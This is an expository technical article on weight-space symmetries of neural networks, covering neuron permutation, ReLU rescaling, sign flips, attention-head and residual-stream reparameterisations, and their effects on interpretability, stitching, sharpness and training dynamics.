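# Weight-space symmetries that leave a neural network's function unchanged

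## Networks, weights and what it means to compute the same function

A weight-space symmetry is a way of changing a neural network's weights that leaves its output the same for every input. Almost every network in common use has a great many. Two networks can therefore compute the same function even when almost none of their weights match, which makes it harder to compare trained networks, average them, or interpret their individual parts. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025) traces the best-known case, reordering the neurons in a layer, to a 1990 paper.

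### Weights, neurons and layers

A network with one hidden layer is enough to show most of what matters:

f(x) = W₂ σ(W₁x + b₁) + b₂

The input x is a list of numbers. Each row of the matrix W₁ holds the incoming weights of one neuron, or unit. The neuron multiplies the inputs by these weights, sums the results and adds its bias, which is its entry in the vector b₁. It then applies a fixed nonlinear function σ, the activation function, to the total, and the result is the neuron's activation. The network computes its output by multiplying the activations by the matrix W₂ and adding a final bias, b₂, so each column of W₂ holds one neuron's outgoing weights. The layer is called "hidden" because its activations appear in neither the input nor the output. In deeper networks, each hidden layer after the first takes the previous layer's activations as its input.

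Three activation functions will come up often, and each allows a somewhat different set of symmetries. ReLU, defined as max(0, z), leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Tanh is an S-shaped curve between −1 and 1, with tanh(−z) = −tanh(z). GELU is a smooth relative of ReLU that multiplies z by the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. Without σ, the network is linear and the two matrices combine into their product W₂W₁.

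The letter θ stands for all the weights and biases together, and "weights" will usually include the biases. One value of θ is a weight setting, a point in a space with as many dimensions as the network has weights. Training starts from a random point and moves it to lower the loss, a number measuring how far the outputs are from their targets.

Most language models use a more elaborate design, the transformer. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes its components as reading from and writing to a shared residual stream, a vector at each position in the text that runs through all the layers. Attention heads move information between positions. Each head computes a query, a key and a value from each position's vector. The inner products of queries with keys set how much each position takes from the others, and an output matrix maps the resulting mix of values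 back into the stream. A feed-forward layer then applies the one-hidden-layer formula above to each position separately and adds the result to the stream. Normalisation steps rescale the vector to a standard size before the components read it.

### Symmetries, orbits and fibres

Lim, Putterman and colleagues (2024), in *The Empirical Impact of Neural Parameter Symmetries, or Lack Thereof*, define a parameter symmetry as a map g from weight settings to weight settings such that f(x; gθ) = f(x; θ) for every input x and every θ. Definitions usually also require g to be invertible. Changing a neuron's incoming weights leaves the function unchanged when all its outgoing weights are zero, but this is not a symmetry in this sense because the same change can alter the function at other weight settings.

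The smallest example is a linear network with one input, one hidden neuron, one output and no biases, which computes f(x) = w₂w₁x. Multiplying w₁ by any nonzero number c and dividing w₂ by c leaves the function unchanged. The settings (w₁, w₂) = (2, 3), (4, 1.5) and (−2, −3) all compute 6x.

These changes form a group, which means that applying two in turn gives another (c followed by d is the same as cd), one of them does nothing (c = 1), and each has an inverse that undoes it (1/c). The rotations and reflections of an equilateral triangle, which Zhao and colleagues use as their illustration, also form a group. In a wider linear network, an invertible matrix G takes the place of c. W₁ becomes GW₁, b₁ becomes Gb₁ and W₂ becomes W₂G⁻¹, so G and its inverse cancel.

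The orbit of a weight setting is the set of all weight settings that the symmetries can turn it into. The orbit of (2, 3) is the curve w₁w₂ = 6. *A Survey of Weight Space Learning* (Han, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes the quotient space, which removes this redundancy by treating each orbit as a single point.

A fibre is the set of all weight settings that compute a given function. The fibre of 6x is again the curve w₁w₂ = 6, so here the orbit and the fibre are the same set. An orbit always lies inside a fibre but need not fill it. For example, the fibre of the zero function is the two axes, where w₁ = 0 or w₂ = 0, and it contains three separate orbits: the origin, the rest of one axis, and the rest of the other. No choice of c leads from one of these orbits to another. The same thing happens in ReLU networks. In an example that Zhao and colleagues take from earlier work, a single neuron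 computes ReLU(ax + b), and both (a, b) = (0, 0) and (0, −1) give zero everywhere, though no rescaling turns one into the other.

Read literally, the definition of a symmetry admits a map that swaps two weight settings computing the same function and leaves every other setting alone, since that map is invertible and never changes the function. If such maps count, every orbit automatically fills its fibre, so it is pointless to ask whether the known symmetries are the only ones. That question is meaningful only for a stated family of transformations, such as reordering and rescaling, and "orbit" always means the orbit under that family.

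Symmetries can be continuous or discrete, and the toy network has both kinds. Increasing c smoothly from 1 moves the weights along one branch of the curve w₁w₂ = 6. This is a continuous symmetry, which turns a single solution into a connected curve or surface of solutions with the same loss. Setting c = −1 moves the weights to the other branch, and no path of equivalent settings connects the two. This is a discrete symmetry, which produces separate copies of a solution. Reordering neurons is also discrete, while rescaling ReLU units and changing coordinates inside attention heads are continuous. The distinction affects how much can be learned about the weights from the network's behaviour. As *Local Identifiability of Networks with Nonlinear Node Dynamics* (2024) points out, the equivalents under a discrete symmetry are isolated, so the weights can still be unique within a small neighbourhood.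 A continuous symmetry rules out even this local uniqueness, because some equivalent weights are arbitrarily close.

### The same function, the same outputs on some data, the same loss

A change of weights is often called a symmetry if it preserves the network's function on all inputs, its outputs on a particular set of data, or only its loss.

Suppose every image in a training set has a black pixel, with value 0, in the same corner. The weights on this pixel are always multiplied by zero, so changing them doesn't affect any output on the training set, but it can change the output for an image with a bright corner. Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, work out the general case for linear networks with one hidden layer, where the training data don't constrain how the first layer maps input directions that never occur in them. Zhao and colleagues give a construction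 for nonlinear networks in which any invertible matrix can act on W₁, provided that W₂ changes by a compensating amount computed from one chosen data point. This preserves the output at that point, but not necessarily at other inputs.

Preserving the loss is weaker in another way, because the outputs may change. For example, some methods train a network without labels, using a loss that depends only on the inner products between its outputs for pairs of inputs. Applying the same rotation to all the outputs changes them but not the loss.

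Whether a change to the weights preserves the function can depend on where we define the network's end. A classifier typically ends with a softmax, which turns a list of scores into probabilities, and adding the same number to every score doesn't change those probabilities. A weight change that shifts the scores this way therefore preserves f if f includes the softmax, but if f ends at the scores, it changes f and preserves only the probabilities.

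A weight change that preserves a network's function also preserves its outputs on any data set, and therefore its loss. The converses can fail, since two networks can have the same loss but different outputs, or the same outputs on one data set but different outputs elsewhere. From here on, "symmetry" without a qualifier means a change that preserves the function for all inputs. Two training runs that reach the same loss have usually found different functions, so no symmetry can map one exactly onto the other. Reordering the neurons of one network may still bring it close enough to the other that the loss stays low along a straight line between their weights, but this is a finding about trained networks and does not follow from the definition alone.

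### What a function determines

In statistics, a model is identifiable if different parameter values always lead to different predictions, so that enough data would determine the values. Almost no network with a hidden layer is identifiable in this sense, because reordering its hidden neurons leaves the function unchanged. A more useful notion for networks is identifiability up to a symmetry, which means that any two weight settings with the same function differ only by a change that the symmetry allows. In *The Symmetries of Three-Layer ReLU Networks*, Gegenfurtner, Grillo and Montúfar (2026) call a setting identifiable if reordering and rescaling account for every other setting with the same function. They also show that this fails for many deeper ReLU networks.

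A network's function might determine its weights, the activations of a hidden layer, or the similarities between those activations. If it determined the weights, it would also determine the other two, but it might still determine either of those without determining the weights.

A network's function can determine a layer's activations at best up to the symmetries that act on that layer. *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations* (Godfrey, Brown and colleagues, 2022) proves that when a matrix acts on a layer's incoming weights and the next layer cancels it, the activations in between change by a corresponding matrix. For example, reordering the neurons reorders the activation vector. In a linear network without biases, replacing W₁ with GW₁ changes every hidden vector h to Gh.

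Similarities are a harder case because only some symmetries change them. Researchers often summarise a layer by its representational similarity matrix, the table of inner products between its responses to each pair of probe inputs. For example, two ReLU neurons might have activations A = (1, 3), B = (0, 3) and C = (2, 0) on three inputs. The inner product of A with B is 9 and that of A with C is 2, so A is more similar to B. Swapping the two neurons changes neither number. Multiplying the first neuron's incoming weights and bias by 10 and dividing its outgoing weights by 10 also preserves the function, but the activations become (10, 3), (0, 3) and (20, 0). The inner products are then 9 and 200, so A is more similar to C. Cosine similarity, which divides by the vectors' lengths, gives the same reversal. It falls from 0.95 to 0.29 for A and B and rises from 0.32 to 0.96 for A and C.

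*Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (Theiss, Saxe and colleagues, 2026) shows that ReLU networks with spare neurons can compute exactly the same function and have nearly uncorrelated similarity matrices. By contrast, Braun and colleagues single out the linear networks that solve a given task with the smallest total squared weights. These networks all have the same similarity matrix, although their activations can still rotate.

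### Why this matters for reading neurons and directions

Much interpretability research assigns meanings to parts of a network. A researcher may say that a neuron responds to the colour blue, or that a direction in the residual stream stands for refusal. A network's weights can sometimes be changed without changing its output on any input. Whether the researcher's statement still holds after such a change depends on which changes the architecture allows in that part of the network.

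In a hidden layer with an elementwise activation function, the neurons define a special set of axes. *Relative Representations* (2024) notes that for ReLU, GELU and sigmoid (an S-shaped curve like tanh, running from 0 to 1), the only linear changes of coordinates compatible with the activation function are those that reorder and rescale the axes. The order of the neurons is therefore arbitrary, as is the scale of a ReLU neuron's activation, but each neuron still corresponds to an axis. Barez and colleagues call such a coordinate system a privileged basis and contrast it with the residual stream, where no operation singles out the coordinates and meaningful directions need not align with the axes.

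Godfrey and colleagues tested a consequence of this on image classifiers by counting how many units matched human-labelled concepts. Rotating the coordinates away from the individual neurons lowered the count in a standard ResNet-50, but not in versions with no activation function where the rotation was applied. They tentatively suggest that this result may justify studying single neurons in ReLU layers, and only there.

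Ignoring these symmetries can make a measurement unreliable. In *Representation Measurements Under Function-Preserving Reparameterizations*, Karasan (2026) examined a procedure that uses a language model's hidden states to judge whether a retrieved passage contains the evidence for an answer. The procedure decides how many principal components of the hidden states to keep by comparing the variation along them with the variation along those found after shuffling each coordinate separately. Rotating the hidden states doesn't change the original variation, but it changes the effect of the shuffling. Across five models, rotations that preserved the model's function changed a median of 26 percent of the verdicts, whereas rerunning the procedure with new random seeds changed none of 1,200. Scores that don't depend on the choice of coordinates remained stable and distinguished the passages about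 equally well.

Armenta (2026) argues in *Hidden Activations are not Enough I* that hidden activations are a property of a network with a particular choice of weights, not of the function it computes. The paper studies an alternative that is the same for any two networks that compute the same function around an input. Hidden activations are still useful, however. When Armenta used both to detect adversarial inputs, which someone has altered to fool the classifier, ordinary activations did better with five of the six detectors. The arbitrary choice of coordinates may do no harm in work inside one fixed network, but it matters when someone compares two networks or mistakes a fact about the coordinates for a fact about what the network computes.

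Removing every weight symmetry would not make explanations unique either. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a tiny network, with two hidden layers of three neurons each, to compute exclusive-or, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. They then searched the network exhaustively, keeping its weights fixed, and found many subnetworks that reproduce its behaviour perfectly, and several consistent interpretations of a single subnetwork.

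## Permuting neurons and rescaling ReLU units

Reordering neurons and rescaling ReLU units both multiply a layer's incoming weights and biases by a matrix. Applying this matrix before or after the activation function gives the same result, so its inverse in the next layer's weights cancels it and leaves the network's function unchanged.

### Deriving the two symmetries

A permutation matrix P has a single 1 in each row and each column and zeros elsewhere, so Pz lists the entries of z in a new order. Its transpose Pᵀ restores the old order, which means that PᵀP is the identity matrix. To reorder the neurons of f(x) = W₂ σ(W₁x + b₁) + b₂, replace W₁ with PW₁, b₁ with Pb₁ and W₂ with W₂Pᵀ. The new network computes

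W₂Pᵀ σ(PW₁x + Pb₁) + b₂

= W₂Pᵀ σ(P(W₁x + b₁)) + b₂

= W₂PᵀP σ(W₁x + b₁) + b₂

= W₂ σ(W₁x + b₁) + b₂.

The third line holds because σ applies the same function to each entry separately, so reordering the entries before or after applying σ gives the same result. The argument uses no other property of σ, so neurons can be permuted with any elementwise activation function.

For rescaling, let D be a diagonal matrix with positive numbers on its diagonal, one per neuron. Replace W₁ with DW₁, b₁ with Db₁ and W₂ with W₂D⁻¹. The steps are the same:

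W₂D⁻¹ ReLU(D(W₁x + b₁)) + b₂

= W₂D⁻¹D ReLU(W₁x + b₁) + b₂

= W₂ ReLU(W₁x + b₁) + b₂.

This time the middle step relies on a special property of ReLU: ReLU(dz) = d ReLU(z) for every positive d. If z is positive, both sides equal dz, and otherwise both are zero. The property fails for negative d. For example, if z = 1 and d = −1, the left side is 0 and the right side is −1.

Consider f(x) = 2 ReLU(x − 1) + 3 ReLU(2 − x). Its two neurons have incoming weights 1 and −1, biases −1 and 2, and outgoing weights 2 and 3. At x = 1.5 the hidden vector is (0.5, 0.5), and the output is 2 × 0.5 + 3 × 0.5 = 2.5. Now multiply the first neuron's incoming weight and bias by 10, divide its outgoing weight by 10, and swap the neurons. The formula becomes

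f(x) = 3 ReLU(2 − x) + 0.2 ReLU(10x − 10).

At x = 1.5 the hidden vector is now (0.5, 5), but the output is still 3 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 5 = 2.5. At x = 3 both versions give 4. The matrix A = PD, with rows (0, 1) and (10, 0), makes both changes at once.

Navon, Shamsian and colleagues (2023), in *Equivariant Architectures for Learning in Deep Weight Spaces*, credit Robert Hecht-Nielsen, who wrote the 1990 paper on permutation, with observing that reordering hidden neurons leaves a network's function unchanged. Chen, Lu and Hecht-Nielsen (1993), in *On the Geometry of Feedforward Neural Network Error Surfaces*, studied tanh networks, which also have sign-flip symmetries. Because tanh(−z) = −tanh(z), multiplying a neuron's incoming weights, bias and outgoing weights all by −1 leaves the output unchanged. Two tanh neurons can be arranged in two orders with four choices of sign, so a typical setting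 of the weights has eight equivalent versions, including itself. These changes move weights or flip their signs without changing their magnitudes, so all eight versions lie on one sphere around the origin.

Chen and colleagues also looked for small regions of weight space that contain at least one version of every network. For networks with a single output, one such region consists of the settings whose outgoing weights are all positive and in increasing order. A search for good weights could stay inside this region without missing any function, apart from borderline cases such as zero weights. Rescaling changes the sizes of the weights and so moves a setting off its sphere, which is why it affects training in ways that permutation does not.

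### Deep, convolutional and residual networks

In a deeper network each hidden layer has its own matrix. Let Aₘ be the matrix PD chosen for layer m, and replace that layer's weights and biases as follows:

Wₘ → AₘWₘAₘ₋₁⁻¹ and bₘ → Aₘbₘ.

The inverse on the right undoes the change made to the previous layer. If that layer's activations have changed from h to Aₘ₋₁h, the new weights first turn them back into h, then apply Wₘ, and then apply Aₘ. The matrix must be the identity at the input and output, because reordering pixels or class scores would change the function. We can choose each hidden layer's matrix independently. Navon and colleagues used the permutation part of this formula to design networks that take another network's weights as input and account for the fact that the order of its neurons is arbitrary.

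A convolutional layer slides small filters over an image, and each filter produces one channel, a grid of that filter's responses at every position. Erdogan (2025) notes in *Geometric Flow Models over Neural Network Weights* that channels take the place of neurons here. Permuting them means reordering the layer's filters and, within every filter of the next layer, the slices applied to each channel. The positions within a filter stay fixed because they correspond to places in the image. Rescaling also works channel by channel.

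Many image networks add batch normalisation before the activation function. This step subtracts each channel's mean over a batch of examples, divides by its standard deviation, and then applies a learned gain and shift. Multiplying the channel's incoming weights by 10 multiplies its standard deviation by 10 too, and the division removes the change, so the next layer doesn't have to compensate. Separately, we can still multiply the gain and shift by a positive number and divide the outgoing weights by it. Godfrey and colleagues show that each ReLU channel therefore has two independent scales instead of one. (In practice a tiny constant in the division makes the first one slightly inexact, and a network that uses stored means and standard deviations needs those changed as well.)

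Residual networks restrict the choice of permutation. A block in such a network computes a vector g from its input h, then adds g to the copy of h carried past the block by the skip connection. Suppose h = (1, 2) and g = (10, 20), so that h + g = (11, 22). Swapping the entries of both vectors gives (22, 11), which is a reordering of the original sum, but swapping only the entries of g gives (21, 12), which is not. In general, changing h by a matrix A and g by a matrix B gives Ah + Bg, and later layers can undo this for all inputs only if it equals some fixed matrix times h + g. Barring special relations between h and g, that requires A = B. Every layer that writes to the same skip connection must therefore use the same permutation and, for the same reason, the same scales. Layers inside a block whose output is not added to the skip path can have their own permutations and scales.

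The restriction is substantial in ResNet-18, a common image classifier. *Interfaces and Modules* (Kozyra and Bronstein, 2026) presents a program that analyzes a network's code to find which weights must be permuted together. ResNet-18 has 20 convolutional layers but only 12 independent permutations. The layers fall into four stages of five. In each stage, three layers write to the same skip path and share a permutation, while the other two are inside blocks and have one each, which makes three permutations per stage.

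### Which changes pass through an activation function

Permutation, rescaling and sign flips are all cases of a rule that Godfrey and colleagues state for any elementwise activation function. An invertible matrix A gives a symmetry if there is an invertible matrix B such that

σ(Az) = Bσ(z) for every vector z.

The incoming weights and bias then become AW₁ and Ab₁, and the outgoing weights become W₂B⁻¹. A and B need not be equal. For instance, if σ squares its input, multiplying the input by 3 multiplies the output by 9.

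For a nonlinear σ, A can only reorder neurons and multiply each by a number. To see why, differentiate the i-th entry of the rule with respect to zⱼ:

σ′(aᵢ₁z₁ + … + aᵢₙzₙ) aᵢⱼ = bᵢⱼ σ′(zⱼ).

Suppose row i of A had two nonzero entries, aᵢⱼ and aᵢₖ. Holding zⱼ fixed while varying zₖ would keep the right side constant, but the input to σ′ on the left would range over all real numbers. Since σ is not linear, σ′ is not constant, so the two sides could not stay equal. Each row of A therefore has exactly one nonzero entry, and since A is invertible, these entries are in different columns. Godfrey and colleagues assume in their proof that σ is differentiable except at finitely many points, which is true of commonly used activation functions.

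We still need to find, for a single neuron, the numbers c for which σ(cz) is a constant multiple of σ(z). For every activation function in the table, the neurons in a layer can also be reordered without changing the network's output.

| Activation function | Factors c allowed on a neuron's incoming weights and bias | Effect on its activation |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | any positive number | multiplied by c |
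| tanh | 1 or −1 | multiplied by c |
| sigmoid | only 1 | none |
| GELU | only 1 | none |
| identity (no activation function) | any nonzero number, and any invertible mixing of neurons | the same change |

In the tanh row, c must be 1 or −1. If scaling the input by c only multiplies the output by a constant, that constant must be 1 or −1 because tanh levels off at those values, and it must equal c because tanh has slope 1 at zero. Sigmoid is always positive and levels off at 1 on the right, so only c = 1 works.

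Although GELU resembles ReLU, rescaling a GELU unit changes its output substantially. GELU(0.5) is about 0.35, so if rescaling by 10 were exact, GELU(5) would be about 3.5, but it is almost exactly 5. For normally distributed inputs and large c, Godfrey and colleagues calculate a typical error of about 0.127c, roughly 18 percent of the typical size of the activation. A standard transformer feed-forward layer with GELU therefore allows permutation but not rescaling, although gated versions of the layer have a rescaling symmetry of their own.

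The rule leaves out symmetries that also change the next layer's bias. Sigmoid satisfies s(−z) = 1 − s(z), so a neuron with outgoing weight w contributes w s(z) = w − w s(−z). The function therefore stays the same if we flip the signs of the neuron's incoming weights, bias and outgoing weight, and add the original w to the next layer's bias. This is the tanh sign flip in another form, because sigmoid is a shifted and stretched tanh.

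### Stitching trained networks together

If two networks differ only by these symmetries, we can cut both at the same layer and connect the early part of one to the late part of the other through a single matrix that translates the activations, without losing accuracy. This procedure, called stitching, can also measure how much of the difference between the hidden layers of separately trained networks comes from the order and scale of their neurons.

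Godfrey and colleagues first checked the theory within single networks. They trained a five-layer convolutional network to about 87 percent accuracy on the ten-class image dataset CIFAR-10. They then applied a random matrix to one layer's weights, froze the network up to that point and retrained the rest. The network recovered much more of its accuracy when the matrix only permuted and rescaled channels than when it was a random rotation. This is what the rule predicts for ReLU, because the next layer can exactly undo permutation and rescaling but cannot undo a random rotation.

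For the main experiment they trained 100 copies of a batch-normalised version from different random starts, averaging 91.3 percent accuracy, and stitched 32 pairs. They then trained only the stitching matrix. The stitched networks nearly matched the originals when the matrix could mix channels in any linear way, and came within 10 percentage points at every layer except one when it could only permute and rescale channels. A rank-one stitching matrix did considerably worse, even though it has 2n − 1 adjustable numbers for n channels, while the permute-and-rescale matrix has only n scales and a choice of order.

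Order and scale therefore account for much, but not all, of the difference between these networks. The remaining difference may be smaller than it looks, because the best permutation is hard to find. The search used matrices that blend several orderings and rounded the result to a true permutation at the end, so it could have missed a better one. Even a perfect score would not show that two networks compute the same function, since stitching measures only accuracy.

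Results were less consistent in other architectures. In ResNet-20, a narrower residual network with 89.9 percent accuracy, the losses were clearly higher, especially in later layers. The wider ResNet-18 generally did better, except at one layer where stitching reduced accuracy to chance. In both networks, stitching inside a residual block hurt performance more than stitching between blocks, partly because the stitching matrix translates the activations inside the block while the skip connection passes the first network's vector to the second untranslated.

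Permuting and rescaling also worked badly between the blocks of vision transformers, image classifiers built on the transformer design. Godfrey and colleagues had expected this because those blocks do not end in an activation function, so their outputs have no privileged basis.

### Rescaling and the sharpness of minima

Rescaling makes it harder to interpret sharpness, a popular measurement of trained networks. A minimum of the loss is flat if the loss stays low when the weights move a little in any direction, and sharp if it rises quickly. Since the 1990s researchers have proposed that networks at flat minima generalise better to new data. A common measure of sharpness is the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian, the matrix of the loss's second derivatives. This eigenvalue is the curvature in the direction where the loss curves most.

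Take a network with one ReLU neuron, no biases, and a single training example with input 1 and target 6. For positive weights its loss is ½(w₁w₂ − 6)², which is zero whenever w₁w₂ = 6. At these minima the Hessian has diagonal entries w₂² and w₁² and off-diagonal entries w₁w₂. One eigenvalue is 0, in the direction along the curve of equivalent weights. The other, which measures the sharpness, is w₁² + w₂². It is 13 at (2, 3) and about 90,000 at (0.02, 300), although both settings compute the same function and so generalise equally well.

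In *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets*, Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017) prove that rescaling a ReLU network's weights can change the sharpness of a minimum without changing the network's function. Multiplying one layer's weights θ₁ by a positive number α and dividing the next layer's weights θ₂ by α leaves the loss unchanged, so L(αθ₁, θ₂/α) = L(θ₁, θ₂). Differentiating twice shows that the first layer's block of the Hessian is divided by α² and the second layer's is multiplied by α². A very small or very large α can therefore make the sharpness as high as we like, as long as the Hessian is not zero to begin with.

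Rescaling also undermines other definitions of flatness. One counts the sharp directions, but if a deep network's Hessian has r nonzero eigenvalues and its smallest layer has n weights, rescaling can push at least r − n of those eigenvalues above any chosen value. A second takes the highest loss within a small distance ε of the minimum. Rescaling can shrink the first layer's weight vector to length ε, and the neighborhood then includes the point where those weights are all zero and the network gives the same output for every input. A third uses the volume of the connected region around the minimum where the loss stays nearly constant. That volume is infinite at every minimum where neither layer is zero, because the region extends along the whole curve of rescaled weights.

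Dinh and colleagues' argument concerns definitions of flatness. They prove that a sharp minimum can generalise well, but they accept the experimental finding that, among the minima training reaches, those that generalise well tend to be flatter. They also found no similar problem, for ordinary ReLU networks, with a measure that uses only a random selection of directions.

Rescaling can raise the sharpness without limit but may not be able to reduce it below some minimum. In the example above, w₁² + w₂² reaches its minimum of 12 when the two weights are equal. *Deep linear networks for regression are implicitly regularized towards flat minima* (2024) finds that in linear networks of any depth, the sharpness is likewise arbitrarily high when one layer's weights are small enough, and its lower limit grows in proportion to depth. The lowest sharpness over all rescalings is a fairer basis for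 comparing two ReLU networks than the sharpness at one setting, which depends on an arbitrary choice of scale.

### What training does to a neuron's scale

Training gives each neuron a particular scale, even though the loss doesn't depend on it. Du, Hu and Lee (2018), in *Algorithmic Regularization in Learning Deep Homogeneous Models*, prove that the starting weights determine this scale under gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps.

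Write u for a ReLU neuron's incoming weights and bias and v for its outgoing weights. Rescaling does not change the loss, so L(cu, v/c) = L(u, v) for every positive c. Differentiating with respect to c and setting c = 1 gives

u · ∇ᵤL − v · ∇ᵥL = 0,

where ∇ᵤL and ∇ᵥL are the gradients of the loss with respect to u and v. Under gradient flow u changes at the rate −∇ᵤL and v at the rate −∇ᵥL, so

d/dt (‖u‖² − ‖v‖²) = −2u · ∇ᵤL + 2v · ∇ᵥL = 0.

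The difference between the neuron's squared incoming and outgoing norms stays the same throughout training. (This derivation assumes the loss is differentiable. Du and colleagues also handle the corner of ReLU at zero.)

In the one-neuron example, starting at (0.5, 0.4) fixes the difference w₁² − w₂² at 0.09. Gradient flow must then end at about (2.46, 2.44), where w₁w₂ = 6 and the sharpness is just above 12. Starting at (10, 0.1) leads to about (10.02, 0.60), where the sharpness is about 101. Small initial weights lead to a nearly balanced network because the difference starts small and stays small while the weights grow. Adding up the differences over a layer gives the same result for whole weight matrices. Du and colleagues offer this as an explanation for why the layers of trained networks often have similar magnitudes.

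A larger family of continuous symmetries gives more conserved quantities. When there is no activation function between two layers, any invertible matrix can act on the neurons, and gradient flow preserves the entire matrix W₁W₁ᵀ − W₂ᵀW₂ (leaving out biases). Each diagonal entry is the difference between a neuron's squared incoming and outgoing weight norms. Permutation has no corresponding conservation law because we cannot reorder neurons by a small amount, so there is nothing to differentiate.

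The conservation is only approximate in real training, which takes finite steps. One step of size η changes the difference by η²(‖∇ᵤL‖² − ‖∇ᵥL‖²), which is small when η is small. In the one-neuron example, each step multiplies the difference by 1 − η²r², where r is the current error w₁w₂ − 6. Ordinary steps therefore move the two weights slightly towards balance. The derivation does not apply to optimisers such as Adam, which adjust each weight's step separately and so do not follow the gradient.

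Weight decay pushes towards balance much more directly. It adds a penalty of (λ/2) times the sum of all squared weights to the loss, where λ sets its strength. Rescaling a neuron by c leaves the original loss alone and makes its share of the penalty proportional to

c²‖u‖² + ‖v‖²/c².

The derivative of this expression is zero when c⁴ = ‖v‖²/‖u‖². The incoming and outgoing weights then both have norm √(‖u‖‖v‖), and the sum has its minimum, 2‖u‖‖v‖. Every ReLU neuron therefore has equal incoming and outgoing norms at any minimum of the combined loss, since otherwise rescaling that neuron alone would lower the penalty. If the penalty excludes biases, as it often does, the incoming norm excludes them too.

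The approach to balance can be slow. When the penalty covers biases as well, weight decay adds −λu and −λv to the rates of change, and repeating the calculation above gives

d/dt (‖u‖² − ‖v‖²) = −2λ(‖u‖² − ‖v‖²).

The imbalance therefore shrinks exponentially at the rate 2λ. With plain gradient descent, a step size of 0.1 and λ = 0.0001, it takes about 50,000 steps to fall to 37 percent of its starting value. A network trained for fewer steps may still reflect its initial scales.

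Anyone who needs a definite scale can impose one after training. Erdogan, who trained a generative model to produce network weights, first divided each ReLU neuron's incoming weights by their length and multiplied its outgoing weights by that length. This removes the freedom to rescale but not the freedom to permute, which Erdogan handled separately by aligning every network to a common reference. Weight decay has the same limitation, because reordering neurons does not change the sum of squared weights. Training therefore does not favor any particular order, and two runs from different random starts will generally place similar neurons in different positions.

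## Invertible maps inside attention heads and along the residual stream

An activation function restricts the changes of coordinates in a hidden layer to reordering and rescaling. When two weight matrices have no activation function between them, inserting any invertible matrix and its inverse between them leaves their product unchanged, as in a linear network. Transformers allow this inside every attention head and, with some restrictions, along the whole residual stream.

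### Inside one attention head

Papers on transformers usually write vectors as rows, so matrices act from the right. Let xₘ be the vector, with d entries, that a head receives at position m. A head of width k has three d × k matrices, W_Q, W_K and W_V, which produce its queries, keys and values, and a k × d output matrix W_O. The score that position m gives to position n is the inner product of m's query and n's key, divided by √k:

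sₘₙ = xₘ W_Q W_Kᵀ xₙᵀ / √k.

A softmax turns position m's scores into weights aₘₙ that add up to 1, and the head then adds this vector to the stream at position m:

Σₙ aₘₙ xₙ W_V W_O.

The four matrices affect the result only through the QK product W_QW_Kᵀ and the OV product W_VW_O. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) bases its analysis of attention on this fact. The QK product determines which positions a head takes information from, and the OV product determines what information it takes and how it adds that information to the residual stream.

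Now choose any two invertible k × k matrices M and N, and replace W_Q with W_QM, W_K with W_KM⁻ᵀ (the transposed inverse), W_V with W_VN and W_O with N⁻¹W_O. Both products stay the same:

W_QM (W_KM⁻ᵀ)ᵀ = W_Q M M⁻¹ W_Kᵀ = W_QW_Kᵀ

W_VN N⁻¹W_O = W_VW_O.

For example, a query (1, 2) and a key (3, 1) have inner product 5. If M has rows (1, 1) and (0, 1), the query becomes (1, 3) and the key becomes (2, 1), and the inner product is still 5. Conversely, if W_Q and W_K have rank k, every other pair of matrices with the same product can be obtained from them using some M.

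Individual coordinates of a query, key or value therefore have no meaning on their own, unlike the neurons of a ReLU layer. The sizes of these coordinates are also arbitrary. *Same Function, Different Gradients* (2026) considers the simplest case, multiplying W_Q by a positive number c and dividing W_K by it. This divides the gradient with respect to W_Q by c and multiplies the gradient with respect to W_K by c, so a ranking of heads by gradient size can change even though the function does not.

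Biases change along with their matrices, so the query bias b_Q becomes b_QM. Kozyra and Bronstein point out that the key bias has no effect in the basic design, because it adds the same amount to all of a position's scores, which doesn't change the softmax output. The value bias is nearly as redundant. Because the weights aₘₙ add up to 1, it contributes the constant vector b_VW_O, which the layer's output bias could supply instead.

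An attention layer adds up the outputs of its heads, so we can also reorder the heads as long as each keeps its own four matrices.

### Gated feed-forward layers

Many current language models use a gated feed-forward layer, which computes

(φ(xW_gate) ⊙ xW_up) W_down,

where φ is a smooth activation function and ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. Each neuron has a gate, which passes through φ, and a value, which does not. Li and Shen (2026), in *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers*, describe the resulting symmetry: multiply a neuron's column of W_up by any nonzero number and divide its row of W_down by the same number.

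Suppose a neuron's gate is 0.5 and its value is 4, so its activation is 2. Multiplying the neuron's column of W_up by −10 changes the value to −40 and the activation to −20, and dividing the outgoing weights by −10 restores the output. A ReLU neuron allows only positive factors, but the value branch is linear, so both the sign and the size of a gated neuron's activation are arbitrary. The gate's weights have to stay as they are, because scaling the input to φ does not scale its output by the same factor. Values of different neurons cannot mix, since each multiplies its own gate. Neurons can swap places if their columns of W_gate and W_up move together.

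### From any invertible map to rotations

Every component of a transformer takes its input from the residual stream through reading matrices (W_Q, W_K, W_V, W_gate and W_up) and adds its output back to it through writing matrices (W_O and W_down). An embedding matrix E turns each token into its initial vector, and an unembedding matrix U turns the final vector into a score for each possible next token.

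If we ignore normalisation, multiplying E and every writing matrix on the right by an invertible d × d matrix A changes every vector x in the stream to xA. Multiplying U and every reading matrix on the left by A⁻¹ cancels this, so every head and neuron receives the same input as before. Elhage and colleagues concluded from the linearity of the stream that it has no privileged basis.

Normalisation removes much of this freedom. RMSNorm divides a vector by the root mean square of its entries, which equals its length ‖x‖ up to a constant factor. For a fixed matrix B to cancel A after this division, we need

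(xA / ‖xA‖) B = x / ‖x‖ for every x,

or xAB = (‖xA‖ / ‖x‖) x. The matrix AB must therefore stretch every vector without turning it, which is possible only if it stretches all of them by the same factor g. Then ‖xA‖ = g‖x‖ for every x, so A = gG, where G preserves lengths, and B = Gᵀ. Matrices that preserve lengths are called orthogonal and satisfy GGᵀ = I. They are the rotations and reflections, and papers in this area often call both "rotations".

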